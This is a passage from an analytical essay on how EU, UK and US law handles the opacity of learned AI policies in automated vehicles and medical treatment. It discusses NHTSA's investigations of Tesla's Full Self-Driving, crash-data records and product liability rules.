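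That effect is small for cars because Article 2(2) leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Lawmakers must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules, but manufacturers do not have to meet them directly. Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle handles a range of traffic scenarios, document its design and hazard analysis for auditors, and report on safety after sale. It suggests an acceptable rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same reasoning as the RAND calculation, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. No manufacturer could do this before approval, so the authorities have to rely on scenarios, audits and later monitoring.

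Eriksson connects this approach with the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and machine learning produces rules too complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds that a car's behaviour also emerges from its interactions with an open environment. This opacity would remain even if engineers could read the whole network, because they still could not foresee everything other drivers might do. European regulators test the whole system, monitor it after sale and limit where the vehicles may drive, but in Eriksson's view they never resolve the uncertainty before approval. That criticism is fair, but it also weakens the case for requiring interpretability instead, because explaining the network alone could not resolve the uncertainty either.

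Fully automated vehicles are still rare in Europe. Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* reports that automated driving in the EU generally stops at Level 3, where the car drives itself in limited conditions and a person must take over on request. UN Regulation 157 covers one such system, which keeps a car in its lane on motorways. A UN working group agreed a broader draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and put it forward for a vote in June. The draft again relies on a safety case, tests and monitoring.

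Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A policy trained by imitation may have learned from drivers who were neither careful nor competent, so high accuracy in reproducing their demonstrations would be poor evidence that it meets this standard. Applications to run driverless taxis and buses have opened, according to Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*.

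The United States requires the least in advance. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* cites a Reuters report that fully self-driving cars need no special federal approval if they keep the traditional human controls. Using a learned driving policy therefore does not by itself raise a question of federal approval. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so in September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether Tesla had properly certified about 1,000 of them.

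### Supervision in use

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation for the person who uses a treatment policy. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A hospital might correctly interpret an output of 0.8 as meaning that clinicians treated 80% of similar patients, without knowing why the policy grouped this patient with them. The instructions for use must cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A manufacturer could argue that a black box has no such ability, so the requirement does not apply.

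Article 14 has a requirement that is easier to test, which is that the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override it. In the experiments on sepsis dosing and respiratory failure, explanations did not clearly help clinicians do this. An assessor could therefore ask for a trial in which some of the advice is wrong, and count how often doctors reject the wrong advice. This would measure how well oversight works, whatever kind of explanation the manufacturer provides.

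Patients have only a limited right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for uses on the Act's separate list. That list includes emergency triage but not a treatment policy that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. EU data-protection law may fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about credit scoring, that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. That wording addresses Rudin's worry about plausible but inaccurate explanations better than the AI Act does. However, the right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would usually not cover a decision in which a doctor really weighs the policy's advice.

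Regulators concentrate on warnings when they consider what drivers need. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about cars that ran red lights, asks whether the system shows its intended manoeuvres accurately, conspicuously and early enough for a driver to intervene. A display that reads "proceeding through junction" while the light is red would give that warning without explaining why the car is proceeding. The supervising driver mainly has to know what the car is about to do, although the example of the cyclist on the test track shows that displaying causes can help too.

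### Records after a crash

The records required by law are useful for establishing whether a person or the automated system was driving. Under UN Regulation 157, a car stores when its automated system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. The event data recorder in an ordinary American car stores readings such as speed and braking from the last seconds before a crash. Neither record has to include the camera images that the network received, so an investigator could not replay the network's decision from these records alone.

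Knowing who was driving is often enough to settle an important dispute. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that federal investigators established that the person had overridden the software. Explaining the network's inner workings would not have changed that finding. In other cases the record is missing or has yet to be examined. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in California in October 2026, the driver said he had been asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that his statement was the main evidence and that the car's logs could confirm it. Senator Markey's office warns in a letter that a severe crash can disable the equipment that sends data to Tesla, leaving the company's automated reporting with no data.

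NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was engaged within the previous 30 seconds. The order depends on prompt reporting, but many of Tesla's reports arrived several months or more after the crashes, so NHTSA opened an audit (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

The public sees less than NHTSA does, because companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version and the description of the crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed a school board member. Tesla's report confirmed that its driver assistance was engaged, but the details were redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about other federal records. In these cases, making the network interpretable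 would help the public learn the cause only if somebody also had to disclose the interpretation.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a person must watch the road at all times. Tesla has said that version 12, which reached most users in 2024, replaced hand-written code for city driving with a network trained on millions of video clips. That training probably relied heavily on imitating human drivers. NHTSA does not state in its documents how Tesla trained any version. The fatal crash that prompted much of the investigation happened in November 2023, before most drivers had version 12.

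NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) asked Tesla for the software version in each crash, the speed at impact, the number of visibility alerts and the time between the last alert and the crash. It also asked for lists and copies of video and vehicle logs. Besides these records, it asked for an explanation, in the form of Tesla's own assessment of the causes and the "failure mechanism".

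Seventeen months later, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reported what the agency had learned from nine crashes.

| Question | What the evidence showed | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system warn the driver? | Not until immediately before the crash, if at all | Why it failed to recognise the poor visibility |
| Did it detect the vehicle ahead? | In additional crashes found in Tesla's answers, it lost track of the vehicle or never detected it | Whether glare or dust hid the vehicle from the camera, or the network missed a visible one |
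| Would Tesla's later update have helped? | Tesla thought it might have affected three of the nine crashes | Whether it would have prevented any, and which cars had received it |
| How many similar crashes were there? | Nine identified | The true number, because Tesla's data and labelling were incomplete |

The second row matters most for a learned policy. Tesla may need different hardware if the camera image was washed out, or different training data if the vehicle was visible in the image. An engineer with the original video and the same software version could replay the approach, reduce the glare in the images and see whether the network detected the vehicle. This is the same kind of test as removing a cyclist to check an explanation.

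NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents, according to NHTSA's opening summary. The alleged defect had also narrowed. In 2024 it was FSD's failure to detect or respond properly to poor visibility. By 2026 it was the failure of a separate degradation detection system to detect impaired cameras and warn the driver. It is much easier for investigators to check whether this safeguard worked than to explain the driving policy's trajectory, but a finding about the safeguard does not explain why the policy drove into danger.

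Tesla's "vision failsafe" seems to be partly learned. In the 24 requests of *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the sizes of the training and test datasets for two versions of the failsafe, how many of the examples show fog, glare or dust, and ten random examples of each condition that triggers it. NHTSA also asks for the numbers of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, and the threshold above which the failsafe acts. These numbers would show how Tesla balanced false alarms against misses. NHTSA wants a detailed description of the detection algorithms as well.

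The letter also includes questions about why Tesla changed an alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It requests the background to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which is relevant because Tesla had moved from radar to cameras alone in 2021. People made these decisions and may have written down their reasons. An investigator could therefore find a company at fault from its emails, even if nobody could explain how the network makes its decisions.

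NHTSA asked Tesla whether its newer image processing would have improved detection in each crash and, if Tesla could not tell, why not. It also requested drawings of FSD's planned path. Tesla had until 12 August to answer, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight answers, including the crash-by-crash data, to 23 September.

### Cars that ran red lights

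A second NHTSA investigation covers behaviour closer to the planning faults that imitation can produce. The investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counted 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction against a red light, and in at least some incidents it appeared to have stopped completely first.

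In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including how FSD classified the signal, whether that was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do, and what the driver did. If the log shows that FSD classified a red light as green, the investigator can concentrate on perception. If FSD classified the light as red and the car still planned to go, the fault is probably in planning, but it could have several causes. For example, the car might have started because traffic in the next lane moved, which usually accompanies a green light in recordings of human drivers.

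A log that shows "red" may not explain what an end-to-end network did, because the part that reports the signal's colour to the screen may not determine the trajectory. Similarly, a driving model's stated reason may have little effect on its path. To learn whether the light or the traffic in the next lane made the car go, the investigator would have to rerun the network on the recorded images with the light changed, and separately with that traffic kept stationary.

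Assembling these records is slow. In January 2026 Tesla told NHTSA that 8,313 records still needed manual review, at about 300 a day, and that after that it could process about ten incidents a week, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). At that rate, the 80 complaints, crash reports and media reports that NHTSA had listed would take eight weeks if each described a separate incident. In March NHTSA allowed Tesla to supply a written narrative for incidents where the agreed data was not available, although a narrative written afterwards by the company under investigation is much weaker evidence than a log.

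Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. A local fix may be enough if the cause was a wrong map entry, but if the policy had learned to follow traffic in the next lane, the same fault could appear at other junctions where that lane gets its green light first.

### Who pays when nobody knows the cause?

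The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is meant to make compensation possible without an explanation of a product's internal workings. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

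Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose it, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's preamble extends the safety-rule presumption to products that lack legally required logging.

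The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after evidence has been disclosed. The claimant must still show that the defect or link is likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The preamble gives AI as an example and states that claimants should not have to explain how the system works internally.

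These rules should work well for a driverless car that runs a red light. A court could treat this as an obvious malfunction without asking whether the network misread the signal or followed the next lane. British law protects the victim more directly. Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

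Claims against a treatment policy will be harder to prove. A dose that looks reasonable is not an obvious malfunction, and a patient with sepsis might have died anyway. Suppose a faulty policy raises deaths among 1,000 patients from 200 to 300. The fault caused 100 of the 300 deaths, so any one family can show only a one-in-three chance that it caused their relative's death. If a court reads "likely" as "more likely than not", all 300 families could lose. A faithful explanation might prove the defect, for instance by showing that the policy ignored a fever because nobody had prescribed antibiotics the day before. But it would not establish that a particular patient would have lived without the defect.

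The directive covers manufacturers and others who supply the product. National law still governs claims that a doctor was negligent in following the policy, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. *Regulating driving automation in the EU* argues that EU lawmakers have concentrated on technical standards and neglected who should be criminally liable when a system malfunctions and causes serious harm. A court can order a company to pay without finding anyone at fault, but punishing a person generally requires evidence of what that person knew or should have foreseen.

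### Is it enough to settle responsibility?

Relying on records, strict liability and recalls would serve many victims well. A family that needs money for medical care gains little from an explanation of a network's features, and a long dispute about those features could delay payment. American courts can also assign responsibility without such an explanation. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, and ordered it to pay $243 million. Much of the case concerned how Tesla had marketed the system and where it let people use it.

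Strict liability also gives manufacturers a reason to find causes themselves, because each repeated failure costs them money. That incentive is weaker if few victims can prove their claims, as with the sepsis patients, or if a fault is so rare that paying damages costs less than finding it.

Recalls are the weakest part of this answer when the cause is unknown. Waymo updated its whole fleet by November 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA later opened a new investigation because most of the incidents had occurred after that update, and it now wants to identify what caused those later incidents. The records were good enough for people to detect the problem and see that it continued, but they did not lead to a repair that worked.

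Supporters of explanation also sometimes overstate what it can do. Peter Crocker told Computer Weekly that manufacturers are struggling to show why or how their cars make decisions. His company, Oxford Semantic Technologies, sells software for this purpose that compares a car's actions with machine-readable traffic rules. The software could give a regulator useful evidence that a car broke a rule at a red light, but it cannot show why the network made the car go unless those rules actually control the car.

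Sanchi wants the law to require explainability from the design stage. A narrower duty to keep the exact software version and the sensor data from before a serious incident, and to let an independent body replay them with changes, would also help investigators. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* calls for an EU agency that could collect data, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings. Britain's 2024 Act provides for inspectors who investigate automated-vehicle incidents to reduce future risks rather than assign blame. If such inspectors could rerun the policy with the traffic in the next lane held still, they could test a suspected cause without waiting for an interpretable network.
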